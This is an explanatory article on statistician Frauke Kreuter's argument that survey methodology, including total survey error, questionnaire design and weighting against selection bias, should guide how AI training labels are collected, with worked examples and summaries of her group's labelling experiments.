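# Frauke Kreuter on data quality and measurement in AI governance

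## Kreuter's argument and the survey framework behind it

Frauke Kreuter is a statistician and survey methodologist who studies data quality, including the quality of the data used to build artificial intelligence (AI). Survey methodology is the study of how to collect accurate information by asking people questions. It applies to AI because most AI systems use a model, a program that adjusts itself until its outputs fit many examples, and people often supply the answers in those examples. Kreuter argues that such a system deserves trust only if its makers measured the examples well, drew them from the right people and recorded how they did so. Survey researchers have worked on these problems for decades, and Kreuter thinks AI developers and policymakers should use what they know.

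Kreuter came to statistics from the social sciences. She finished a degree in sociology at Mannheim in 1996 and a doctorate in social science research methods at Konstanz in 2001, then spent a postdoctoral year in statistics at the University of California, Los Angeles, according to *Frauke Kreuter* (2018), a profile in the American Statistical Association's magazine, Amstat News. From 2010 she led the statistical methods group at the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, which may be why so many of her examples concern jobs. She has a chair in statistics and data science for the social sciences and humanities at LMU Munich and is also a professor at the University of Maryland. She was president of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body of US pollsters and survey researchers, in 2024–25.

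### The argument in outline

A model learns the patterns in its data, which may not be the ones its makers want. In LMU's *The data treasure hunter* (2022), a profile on the university's website, Kreuter gives the example of online media that tailor job adverts to each reader. The system learns from past clicks. If women have clicked less often on adverts for some kind of job, it shows women fewer of them, and a woman who wants such a job may never see the advert. Kreuter had made the same point about hiring in an interview, LMU's *Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2021), where she said that an algorithm that learns from data covering decades in which white, middle-aged men held certain posts will go on choosing white men for them. She offered both examples as possibilities, not as findings about a particular system.

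These records can be accurate, since the readers did click and the men did hold the posts. But a click is a poor measure of who would want a job, and past appointments are a poor measure of who would do it well. Kreuter makes this point most briefly in *Better Data, Smarter AI* (2025), a short film from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, where she says that a system can learn to predict an outcome perfectly, but if its data are imperfect, "we're predicting the wrong thing". An accuracy test may not reveal the fault, because developers commonly test a model on a random part of the data that they held back from training. The test answers then have the same flaw as the training data, so the model scores well.

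Data cover only what somebody measured and the people somebody reached. Measurement can fail even when a machine does it. A smartphone counts steps without relying on anyone's memory, but Kreuter points out in LMU's *Data scarcity and AI solutions* (2025) that women who carry the phone in a handbag sometimes put the bag down, which makes the count wrong. Data can also miss people. When Germany planned to let patients donate data from their electronic health files, Kreuter told LMU that seriously ill people do not sit and think about donating data, so the interesting cases would be missing. She sees a similar effect in European privacy law, which mostly leaves each person to decide whether to share data. Some groups are more willing to share than others, so algorithms end up fitting the people who take part.

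More data of the same kind will not fill such a gap. According to LMU (2021), Kreuter said in a public lecture in November 2021 that large pools of data are not enough on their own to make algorithms intelligent. Historical datasets often fail to represent the whole of society, and she gave the example of non-binary gender identities, which are almost completely absent. The lecture's abstract, LMU's *KI Lectures* (2021), defines fairness as requiring adequate consideration of different social groups, both in the data and in the patterns that a system finds there.

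AI rules that cover only the finished model therefore miss a main source of failure. A regulator could inspect the job-advert system's code and accuracy score without learning that clicks were the wrong thing to predict. In the 2021 interview, Kreuter called for people to recognise, wherever data arise, that the data must be good and reliable, and for laws that let more people use and share them. She also suggested remedies beyond careful collection, saying that developers can give recent data more weight or add a random component to some decisions. She did not oppose automated decisions as such, since human officials' decisions also vary with the time of day and the number of cases they have already handled.

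In AAPOR's *2025 Presidential Address* (2025), Kreuter told her fellow survey researchers that data collection is "a scientific craft" and that they can identify errors in the data developers use to train AI and to benchmark it, which means comparing models on fixed tests. The framework they would contribute is total survey error, which offers a method for finding out where data went wrong.

### Total survey error

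Total survey error is a framework that lists every source of error between what researchers want to know and the figure they report. Its development began in the 1940s. *The total survey error framework*, part of the sociologist Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit*, explains it with a survey of what adults in France think about online privacy. The researchers have to infer respondents' attitudes from their answers, which is a problem of measurement. They then have to infer the attitudes of all adults in France from those of the respondents, which is a problem of representation. Either bad questions or an unrepresentative sample is enough to make the estimate bad.

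*TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) divides each side into the types of error given in survey textbooks. On the measurement side, the questions may not fit the concept (a failure of validity), a respondent may forget or be less than truthful (response error), and staff may make mistakes when they code and clean the answers (processing error). On the representation side, the list from which researchers draw their sample may leave people out (coverage error), the sample contains only some of the people on the list (sampling error), and those who refuse may differ from those who answer (nonresponse error). Researchers often try to correct such imbalances by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others' so that the group's make-up matches the population's, but a bad correction adds another error.

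Any of these errors can be systematic or random. Imagine that researchers ran the same survey 1,000 times. Bias is the gap between the average of the 1,000 results and the truth, and variance measures how widely the results scatter around their own average. The two add up to the usual measure of total error:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

An invented example shows why the distinction matters for AI. A company wants to know what share of the posts on its platform is toxic. The true share is 20 per cent, but its labellers, who mark each post as toxic or harmless, arrive at 14 per cent, so the bias is 6 points. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is 1 point, roughly what 1,200 independent labels would give. The mean squared error is 36 + 1 = 37, and its square root, the typical size of the error, is 6.08 points. If the company buys ten times as many labels,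 the variance falls to 0.1 but the bias stays the same, so the typical error is the square root of 36.1, or 6.01 points. The company would spend ten times as much on labels to cut its error by about one per cent. With only 300 labels collected by an unbiased method, the typical error would be 2.3 points.

The company cannot see this from its own figures, because it knows the estimate of 14 per cent but not the true value of 20 per cent. It would report a margin of error of about 2 points either way with the first batch of labels and about 0.6 with the larger batch, so the extra spending would make it more confident in a wrong estimate.

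A model that learns from such labels inherits the bias. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, a paper that Kreuter co-wrote, prove this for labels with two values. For any given kind of post, the probability that the model learns is

probability of a toxic label = true probability + false alarms − misses

where "false alarms" stands for the probability that a post is harmless and labelled toxic, and "misses" for the reverse. In the example, labellers might miss 8 of the 20 toxic posts in every hundred and wrongly flag 2 of the 80 harmless ones, which gives 20 + 2 − 8 = 14. The bias vanishes only if false alarms and misses are equally likely for every kind of post, and random slips do not bring that about. Suppose that labellers get one post in ten wrong, whichever kind it is. They miss 2 of the 20 toxic posts but flag 8 of the 80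 harmless ones, and the toxic share comes out at 26 per cent. The rarer the thing that a developer is looking for, the worse this gets, and a larger sample does not reduce it.

This result contradicts a common view in machine learning. Researchers in the field usually divide a model's uncertainty into chance, which they call irreducible, and ignorance, which more data or a better model can reduce. Many add that a large neural network can represent any pattern, so the choice of model hardly matters. Gruber and colleagues reply that this holds only if the data contain every relevant variable, measured without error. They propose a further category, "data uncertainty", for doubt about how a dataset relates to the real world, including what is unknown about how it was made. They also object to the word "irreducible", because better-designed measurement might reduce uncertainty that a larger sample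 may not.

### From the survey to the AI pipeline

Most stages of a survey have a counterpart in producing labelled data. The table shows these counterparts for the toxic-post example, first for measurement and then for representation.

| Survey | Labelled data | An error that can enter here |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Definition of "toxic" | The definition covers insults and leaves out veiled threats |
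| Question | Labelling task: instructions, examples, answer buttons | The examples steer labellers towards obvious cases |
| Answer | Label | A tired labeller clicks "harmless" without reading |
| Coding and editing | Cleaning and aggregation | A majority vote erases what a minority of labellers saw |
| Target population | People whose judgment the model should reflect | The developer never says who they are |
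| Sampling frame | Recruitment platform | People who have not signed up have no chance of selection |
| Respondents | Labellers who take part | Those who accept the work see less toxicity than those who decline |
| Weighting | Adjustment | The developer did not record the traits that matter |

Developers often aggregate labels by collecting several for one item and keeping only the majority's choice. If three out of five labellers call a post toxic, the model receives the same signal as if all five had. Gruber and colleagues cite work in which training on all the votes captures the uncertainty better.

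They also give an example of a problem higher up the table, in the definition and the instructions. Expert coders at statistical institutes sort people's descriptions of their jobs into standard occupations. In one comparison, coders from different institutes agreed on 57 per cent of the occupations. Two coders from the same institute agreed on about 71 per cent at one institute and 84 per cent at another. Evidently each institute had unwritten rules that its staff picked up from one another. A model trained on one institute's codes learns those rules too, and will not transfer cleanly to another institute. Counting the labels or checking each coder's diligence would not have revealed this problem.

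Other researchers have extended the framework to neighbouring fields. Sen and colleagues apply it to digital traces, the posts, likes and page views that people leave online. The platform takes the place of the sampling frame, and because the researchers ask no questions, they have to guess what a "like" was meant to express. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (Puts, Salgado and Daas, 2024) proposes a "Total Machine Learning Error" model, which treats the training set as a sample from a population and the labels as imperfect measurements.

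Puts and colleagues also report an objection from another group of statisticians, Saidani and colleagues, that the survey errors are hard to translate into machine learning. Puts and colleagues concede that this is fundamentally accurate and add that even quantifying each error is difficult. This limits the framework's use to a regulator. The sum in the toxic-post example was easy because the true share was given, but outside an invented example it rarely is. A developer who works through the table will have a list of places to look for errors and perhaps a sense of which matter most, but will not know the total error.

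### Where labelling differs from a survey

Kreuter makes her fullest case to AI researchers in a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. In *Position*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue that lessons from survey methodology can improve the data that train AI models. They call for accurate labels, a diverse set of labellers and openness about how developers collected the labels.

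They acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Survey respondents answer many different questions and finish when the questions run out, while labellers do much the same task repeatedly and often carry on until they choose to stop. One labeller may therefore supply thousands of labels. Because these labels are not independent, the textbook formula for the standard error, which assumes independence, can make the result look more precise than it is.

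Surveys and labeling also differ in purpose. A health insurance survey estimates what share of adults is uninsured. People label posts so that a model can find patterns and predict the labels of posts it has never seen, not to estimate what share of the population finds a given post offensive. Eckman and colleagues accept that the labels on any single post therefore matter less, but hold that the whole set should still represent the population's views.

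That concession may matter more than it seems to, because a model can get the share of toxic posts wrong and still rank the posts correctly. If labellers again get one post in ten wrong, whether or not it is toxic, a post with an 80 per cent chance of being toxic comes out at 74 per cent, one with a 20 per cent chance comes out at 26, and one at 50 per cent stays there. The posts keep their order and stay on the same side of 50 per cent. Given enough data, a filter that removes whatever is more likely toxic than not would therefore remove the same posts as before. So the toxic-post calculation overstates the harm for some uses of a model, though not for those that rely on the probability itself. The errors that do distort the ranking are those that depend on a post's content. If labellers overlook threats in a dialect they do not speak, for example, those posts drop in the ranking and the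 filter lets them through. Survey researchers also worry most about errors of this sort, so the framework remains useful even where its arithmetic does not apply directly.

Survey respondents mostly report on their own opinions, habits and circumstances, whereas labellers mostly judge something outside themselves, such as a photograph or a product review. A labeller's own outlook may have little effect on whether they say a photo contains a bicycle. The difference is smaller in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that labellers prefer. A labeller choosing the more helpful of two replies is giving an opinion, and Eckman and colleagues expect the feedback that future models need to increasingly resemble opinion poll answers.

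## Collecting accurate labels from people

### The four steps of an answer

Survey researchers have a standard account of how people answer questions, which Kreuter and her co-authors use to predict where labels will go wrong. Eckman and colleagues describe four steps. In comprehension, a person works out what the question and answer options mean. In retrieval, they search their memory for relevant information. In integration, they combine this information into an answer, and in mapping, they fit that answer to the options. People sometimes go back a step, for example when the options make them reread the question.

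Suppose an RLHF labeller has to say which of two chatbot replies is more helpful. A tenant has asked whether they may stop paying rent because the heating has broken. Reply A is short and says yes. Reply B is long, explains that the law differs from place to place, and suggests writing to the landlord first.

Errors can start with the word "helpful", which one labeller may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another practical, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. At the retrieval step, the labeller may know nothing about tenancy law, or may remember only a quarrel with their own landlord. Integration requires the effort of weighing A's clarity against the risk that it is wrong, and a labeller in a hurry may pick B because it looks thorough.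 Someone who thinks both replies are poor still has to choose one if the screen has only two buttons. The developer's file will show "B preferred" whether the labeller checked the law or just liked the longer text.

Satisficing is survey researchers' term for taking mental shortcuts to an answer that is good enough. Eye-tracking studies show that respondents do not read every option in a list, and they take more shortcuts as a survey gets longer. Acquiescence is the tendency to say "yes" to yes/no questions regardless of their content. Some respondents also give answers they know to be wrong. They learn to say "no" when a "yes" would lead to follow-up questions, a habit called motivated misreporting that Kreuter helped to document in surveys.

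Earlier items can change how even careful people judge later ones, which is called an order effect. A very hateful post can make the next one seem milder (a contrast effect) or more hateful (an assimilation effect). People also tend to rely too heavily on suggested answers, which is known as anchoring. Answers about opinions are more vulnerable to these influences than answers about facts, because people often form an opinion only when asked.

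### Experiments on layout and order

Kreuter's group tested whether these effects carry over to labelling. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022) presents preliminary results from 1,007 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research tasks. All labelled the same 20 tweets, but the screens differed. Some labellers chose between "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither". Others first answered whether the tweet contained hate speech, and were asked about offensive language only if they said no. Another group answered the offensive language question first, and were asked about hate speech only if they said yes.

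In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) found that labellers called 41.3 per cent of tweets hate speech when they used a single screen, 46.6 per cent when the hate speech question came first and 39.3 per cent when it came second. They called about 81, 82 and 73 per cent of tweets, respectively, either hate speech or offensive. When the hate speech question came second, answering "no" to the first question finished the tweet, while answering "yes" brought another question. Motivated misreporting would produce such a drop, although the order of the questions might also explain it.

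The order of the tweets also affected the labels. Labellers called a middling group of tweets hate speech 51 per cent of the time after seeing less hateful ones, but 33 per cent of the time after more hateful ones, which suggests a contrast effect. Half of the labellers had a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3 per cent chose it, and it did not change the overall distribution of labels. Eckman and colleagues took this as a preliminary sign that the option does not encourage satisficing. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, a doctoral thesis that Kreuter supervised, calls the option's value unclear. Few people used it to avoid work, but a developer still cannot tell how many of the others were guessing.

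Kern and colleagues then tested whether the layout also affects models trained on the labels. In late 2022 they recruited 917 labellers in the United States through Prolific and assigned them at random to five layouts. Each labeller saw up to 50 tweets from a set of 3,000, and every tweet received three labels of each kind in every layout. They trained separate versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, on the labels from each layout and tested all of them on 750 other tweets with labels from all five layouts. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

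| Layout | Labelled offensive (%) | Labelled hateful (%) | Balanced accuracy, offensive (%) | Balanced accuracy, hateful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both judgments on one screen | 51.6 | 26.8 | 77.2 | 69.0 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8 | 29.6 | 79.2 | 70.4 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5 | 28.2 | 80.2 | 68.1 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4 | 33.5 | 79.7 | 70.1 |
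| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0 | 31.8 | 79.4 | 69.6 |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of each kind. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common layout in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. Labellers may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing both terms together may have made them distinguish more sharply between them. In the last two layouts, labellers gave fewer "yes" answers for each judgment when it came in the second pass, which is consistent with fatigue.

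In their 2024 position paper, Eckman and colleagues summarise this experiment by comparing the single screen with the two-screen layout that put hate speech first. They say that splitting the task raised both rates and led to better models on several measures. The original figures support this for both rates and for three of the four model scores. The single screen scored slightly higher, 0.806 to 0.803, on the fourth, which measures how well the model ranks hateful tweets above others. The summary leaves out Kern and colleagues' conclusion that none of the five layouts was clearly the best. They also did not treat any set of labels as the truth, so a higher score means closer agreement with other labellers and may not mean greater accuracy.

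The model results are also dated, since BERT has about 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is tiny by current standards. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) still presented the BERT scores in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course at AAPOR's May conference, and cited no repeat of the experiment with a current large language model. There is good evidence that layout changes labels, but little on how much this matters for the models people use today.

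Two other studies support the findings on order. According to Beck, a 2024 study by the group found that labellers became slightly less likely to flag tweets as hateful or offensive as the task went on. Because of the study's design, the researchers could not tell whether boredom, practice or something else caused this. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, had already found in three other datasets that preceding items can shift a label in either direction.

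### Checking a machine's suggestion

Developers can save money by having a model suggest each label and paying people only to confirm or correct it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied this arrangement with 2,784 people in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with one figure "according to the AI", and judged whether that figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong.

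Beck and colleagues varied three things at random. Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to reject it. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate tenth. The researchers then scored everyone on the remaining seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

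People who had to type corrections made fewer of them and accepted more wrong figures, as satisficing would predict. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and they were 68 per cent accurate overall, compared with 66 per cent for the others. The difference in accuracy disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. The abstract of the published version (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026, Harvard Data Science Review) mentions the increase in wrong figures accepted but not the decrease in correct figures rejected. The typing requirement therefore does most harm where accepting a wrong figure is worse than rejecting a correct one.

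Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference. The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82 per cent of spelling errors, such as confused digits, but only 31 per cent of errors that required understanding the rules for reporting emissions. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a questionnaire about AI a week earlier, sceptics were more accurate than enthusiasts because they let fewer wrong figures through. The researchers could not assign scepticism at random, so something else about these people might explain the result. Because every participant saw suggestions, the experiment does not show how accurate people would have been without them.

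### A procedure for collecting labels

Kreuter and her co-authors have turned these findings and older survey practice into recommendations, most recently in the 2026 course. In the order in which a developer would meet them, the main steps are these:

1. Write the question and instructions in plain words, and put definitions on the screen, because survey respondents often ignore links. Eckman and colleagues recommended an eighth-grade reading level in 2024, and the 2026 course allows tenth grade. This costs drafting time and screen space. It is also a borrowed rule, since in 2024 Eckman and colleagues knew of no research on whether it improves labels.
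2. Ask for one judgment per screen. For the same 50 tweets, this meant up to 100 screens instead of 50 in the experiment by Kern and colleagues, and yes/no questions can encourage acquiescence. Since no layout was clearly best, they suggest using more than one in the same project.
3. Show the items to each labeller in a random order. Order effects remain, but no single order affects everyone in the same way. This conflicts with active learning, in which an algorithm picks the next item from which the model would learn most. A developer who gives up active learning may have to buy more labels. One compromise would be to let the algorithm choose a batch and then shuffle it, though the batch might still consist mainly of borderline cases.
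4. Run a pilot test. Survey researchers interview a few people about how they understand the questions, then launch the survey with a small group and look at answering times and "don't know" rates. For a large survey, drafting and testing can take months. Beck suggests asking labellers in the pilot to explain each judgment, which would take too long in the full task.
5. Mix in test items with known answers, to catch people who have misunderstood the task or stopped reading. The developer pays for labels that it already has. Test items also need an undisputed answer, which is hard to find when the task asks for opinions.
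6. Keep paradata, the records of how people worked, such as the time they spent on each screen. In surveys, prompts to slow down have worked on people who rush. Collecting such records raises privacy concerns, and they can be weak evidence. In the emissions experiment, time spent on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy, although a link appeared after the researchers controlled for other factors.

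The course also recommends having several people label each item, which multiplies the cost, and treating their disagreement as information. To use that information, a developer has to know where the disagreement comes from. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, a paper that Kreuter co-wrote, divide a label into parts:

label = true label + item difficulty + labeller's tendency + situational noise

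An ambiguous claim may mislead everybody. A labeller without medical knowledge may consistently misjudge medical claims, while a tired one may judge the same claim inconsistently. Better instructions might reduce the first kind of error, training the second and shorter sessions the third. To distinguish consistent errors from occasional ones, the developer needs some people to label the same item twice. Chew and colleagues found evidence of all three kinds of error in a dataset for which several people had judged how one sentence relates to another. For subjective tasks, they also let the true label differ between labellers.

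### Whether the labels are preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues raise a more basic doubt, that a labeller may have no view to measure. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Other answers express a real view, but one that people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

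The datasets Ghafouri and colleagues examined include PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies. One labeller scored the same exchange, in which the user writes "Hello" and the chatbot offers help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Because they classed only unstable ratings, these numbers do not show how common non-attitudes are among all labels.

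The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot are. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 16.7 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. The less consistent half of the labellers also rated harm about 13 points lower on average, so their inconsistency would not cancel out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent labellers, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of requests.

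That figure shows how much the verdicts depend on whose ratings are kept, but not which verdicts are right. A labeller who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent, which might explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Dropping inconsistent people could then replace one bias with another. The ratings are also of single requests, whereas RLHF labellers often choose between two replies. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model, the part of an RLHF system that learns to predict labellers' preferences.

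They found no personal traits that would let a developer screen out inconsistent labellers in advance. As a cheaper check, they suggest repeating a small subset of items to see whose answers stay the same. This would miss a labeller who always reads "helpful" as "supportive", because that person's answers wouldn't change. Finding such a misreading requires interviews or a comparison of how different groups answer, so the pilot test is still necessary.

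### Replacing human labellers

Eckman and colleagues concluded in 2024 that people must still do the most important labelling, though developers might prefer to use models because people are so hard to measure. Models learn from human data, so they can show many of the same response biases. Models trained on other models' output can also degrade, a problem known as model collapse, and may perform worse than models trained on human labels.

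Part of that answer has since weakened. In the 2026 course, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter reported that models match people on narrow, structured tasks, beat paid online workers in some cases, and can produce labels about as good for training as those from people. They still warned that models fail on subjective or ambiguous tasks. Beck's thesis also found that a language model could greatly reduce the cost of labelling satellite images while maintaining quality, especially when researchers used the model's reported uncertainty. Model collapse is also less worrying here, because the model only adds labels to real posts written by people.

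AI developers have replaced some human feedback in training. In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a model evaluates replies against written principles. Anthropic used it to assess harmlessness, while people continued to assess helpfulness. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, largely with automatic checks on tasks such as mathematics and coding, but still used models of human preferences for more general requests. Leading laboratories do not publish what share of their feedback comes from people, so it is unclear how far this change has gone as of 2026.

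Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human feedback may become less central as developers turn to rewards that a program can check, but they say it remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. A program that tests code avoids the errors people make when they are tired or misread a question, but somebody still has to write the test, and it can measure the wrong thing, just as clicks were a poor measure of who wanted a job. No such test can settle which reply would help the tenant more. A model could judge the replies, but a developer would have to ask people to find out whether its judgments match theirs. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter make the same point about synthetic data in general, warning that evaluation becomes circular without humans.

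## Making the data represent the people affected

Accurate answers can still mislead if they come from an unrepresentative group. Kreuter explained this to LMU in 2022 with a story about the statistician Abraham Wald. During the Second World War, engineers examined Allied bombers that had returned from combat and added armour where they found damage. Wald told them to armour the undamaged places instead, because the returning bombers had survived their damage, while those hit elsewhere had crashed and were never examined. Kreuter compared the lost bombers to the seriously ill patients in her data-donation example, whose illness would keep them out of the dataset even though it is what researchers most want to learn about.

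### How selection bias arises

Selection bias is error that occurs when people's chance of taking part is correlated with the answers or labels they give. Eckman and colleagues' 2024 position paper gives the example of a keen cyclist who resents cars parked in bike lanes. This person may be more willing than others to label photographs of possible parking violations, and may also see violations where others see none. If many labellers are like this, a model trained on their labels will find more violations than the public would.

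There is evidence that labellers differ from the public and that their traits affect their labels. Eckman and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's platform for small paid tasks, were younger and poorer than the US population. Of the people who labelled data for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, 22 per cent were Filipino and 22 per cent Bangladeshi. Other studies found that age and education affect whether labellers see a comment on Wikipedia as an attack, and that conservative labellers are less likely to flag anti-Black language. Labellers in the United States were also more likely than those in India to see a bird in ambiguous photographs. Eckman and colleagues infer that the same traits often affect both who labels and how they label, but do not measure how often. Many studies do not record labellers' traits, so they could not detect the problem.

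In an invented example of how the bias arises, a platform has 10,000 users in two equal groups. Members of group A are often targets of abuse, so they notice more of it and are less willing to read it for pay.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of becoming a labeller | 2% | 8% | 5% |
| Labellers | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Posts that members flag | 30% | 10% | 20% among all users, 14% among labellers |

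Everyone in the example labels carefully and honestly, yet the pool flags 14 per cent of posts where the users as a whole would flag 20 per cent. Survey statisticians calculate the gap like this:

bias = covariance(chance of taking part, label) / average chance of taking part

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average of their products minus the product of their averages. The products are 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006 for group A and 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.008 for group B, which average 0.007. The product of the averages is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.010, so the covariance is −0.003. Dividing it by 0.05 gives −0.06, or 6 points too few.

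If everybody became twice as likely to join, the pool would grow to 1,000 labellers, but the bias would stay at 6 points because the covariance and the average chance of joining would both double. With two groups, the bias disappears only if the groups join at the same rate, flag at the same rate, or receive weights that correct the imbalance.

### Recruiting, training and weighting

Eckman and colleagues consider all three options. A developer could recruit labellers more widely, as survey researchers do when they draw a random sample and encourage people to take part with small payments, reminders and appeals to public service. This would remove the bias at its source, but many people have no interest in labelling data for AI, and survey researchers find it increasingly hard to recruit representative samples.

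A developer could instead try to reduce the influence of labellers' traits through feedback, training in implicit bias or more varied examples in the instructions. Eckman and colleagues say that these measures are expensive and hard to scale. The measures could also destroy information. If training taught group A to flag posts as group B does, the labellers would agree with one another, but their flagging rate would be 10 per cent, even further from the users' 20 per cent. Surveys don't try to make respondents more alike, because the differences are part of what they measure.

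Weighting corrects the balance of groups in the pool while keeping the differences between them. Each labeller's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. Group A makes up 50 per cent of users and 20 per cent of labellers, so its members get a weight of 2.5. Group B's weight is 50/80, or 0.625. For an average post, the 30 flags from group A count as 75 and the 40 from group B count as 25, for a total of 100 out of 500, or 20 per cent. Weighting reduces precision somewhat, because the result depends heavily on 100 people. By a standard survey formula, the 500 weighted labellers give about as much precision as 320 unweighted ones.

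The correction works only if the members of group A who join resemble those who do not. Suppose the most frequent targets of abuse stay away and the 100 who join flag only 20 per cent of posts. The weighted figure is then 15 per cent, which is better than the unweighted 12 per cent but still well below the population's 20 per cent. Weighting also fails if the developer did not record the trait that matters. If the developer knows only each labeller's sex, and both groups contain as many women as men, every weight is 1 and the figure stays at 14 per cent. Labellers may also give false answers about themselves to protect their privacy. None of these failures would show in the developer's data, because the weighted pool matches the population on every recorded trait whether or not the labels are right.

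### A test of weighting on models

Eckman and colleagues (2024) left it to later work to test whether weighting improves models. Eckman, Ma and colleagues, including Kreuter, tested this in a simulation in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025). PAIR (Population-Aligned Instance Replication) calculates the usual weights, scales them and rounds them to whole numbers, then copies each label that many times. Developers can therefore use it without changing the training program.

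The researchers took the 3,000 tweets from the group's earlier experiment on screen layouts and drew 12 of the 15 labels for each. They then imagined a population made up equally of two types of people. If half of the real labellers had called a tweet offensive, type A might do so with a probability of 40 per cent and type B with 60 per cent. The researchers varied this shift from 5 to 30 points in either direction. For each size of shift they built four training sets:

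| Training set | Labels per tweet from type A | Labels per tweet from type B |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, larger | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, five times on each set and tested it on 500 other tweets. For offensive language, the average gap between the model's predicted probability and the share of real labellers who had flagged the tweet grew with the unbalanced sets as the two types moved further apart. With PAIR, the gap stayed about as small as with the representative set. The F1 score, which measures how well the model sorts tweets into offensive and harmless, hardly differed between the four sets. So selection bias, like random labelling mistakes, harmed the probabilities more than the sorting.

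PAIR did not help for hate speech, and over part of the range the representative set produced worse probabilities than the others. The design of the simulation may explain this. If 5 per cent of real labellers flagged a tweet, a shift of 20 points raises type B to 25 per cent but can lower type A only to zero. The simulated population then flags 12.5 per cent, but the researchers tested the model against the original 5 per cent. When they repeated the analysis with tweets that 40 to 60 per cent of labellers had flagged, where a 20-point shift is possible in both directions, PAIR improved the probabilities for hate speech as well.

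The simulation also gave PAIR an advantage that a developer would not have. Only one trait affected the labels, and the researchers knew which trait it was and how common it was in the population. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that in real tasks it is hard to know which traits matter and to find reliable population figures for them. They advise developers to search social science research for these traits before collecting any labels.

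### Why a large sample does not help

Surveys about COVID-19 vaccination provide the best evidence that a larger sample does not correct selection bias. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three online surveys with the official count of first doses. By mid-May 2021, a survey that invited Facebook users and received about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses per round, overestimated it by 14 points. A poll by Axios and Ipsos with about 1,000 responses was off by 4.2 points, and its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The Facebook-based survey's margins of error were so small that they almost never included the official figure.

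Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April the Facebook-based survey estimated the vaccination rate no better than a random sample of fewer than ten people would. A random sample of nine people typically has an error of about 17 percentage points on a question that divides the population in half. The equation behind this result multiplies three terms: the correlation between answering the survey and being vaccinated, a term that depends on the share of the population that answered, and the variation between people. Multiplying them gives the covariance formula from the labelling example, applied to the people who answered.

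The surveys also show the limits of weighting. The Facebook-based survey's weights left out education and race. People with no education beyond high school made up 21 per cent of its weighted sample but 39 per cent of US adults, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. Household Pulse did weight on education and race, yet its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues suggest that party loyalty and rural residence, which neither big survey weighted on, may have contributed. To test how much weighting mattered, they gave one round of the Axios-Ipsos poll cruder weights based only on age and gender. Its estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook-based survey in the same period, so careful recruitment had evidently done more than weighting to make the poll accurate. A small sample doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since two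 of three other small or medium-sized surveys also missed the official figure.

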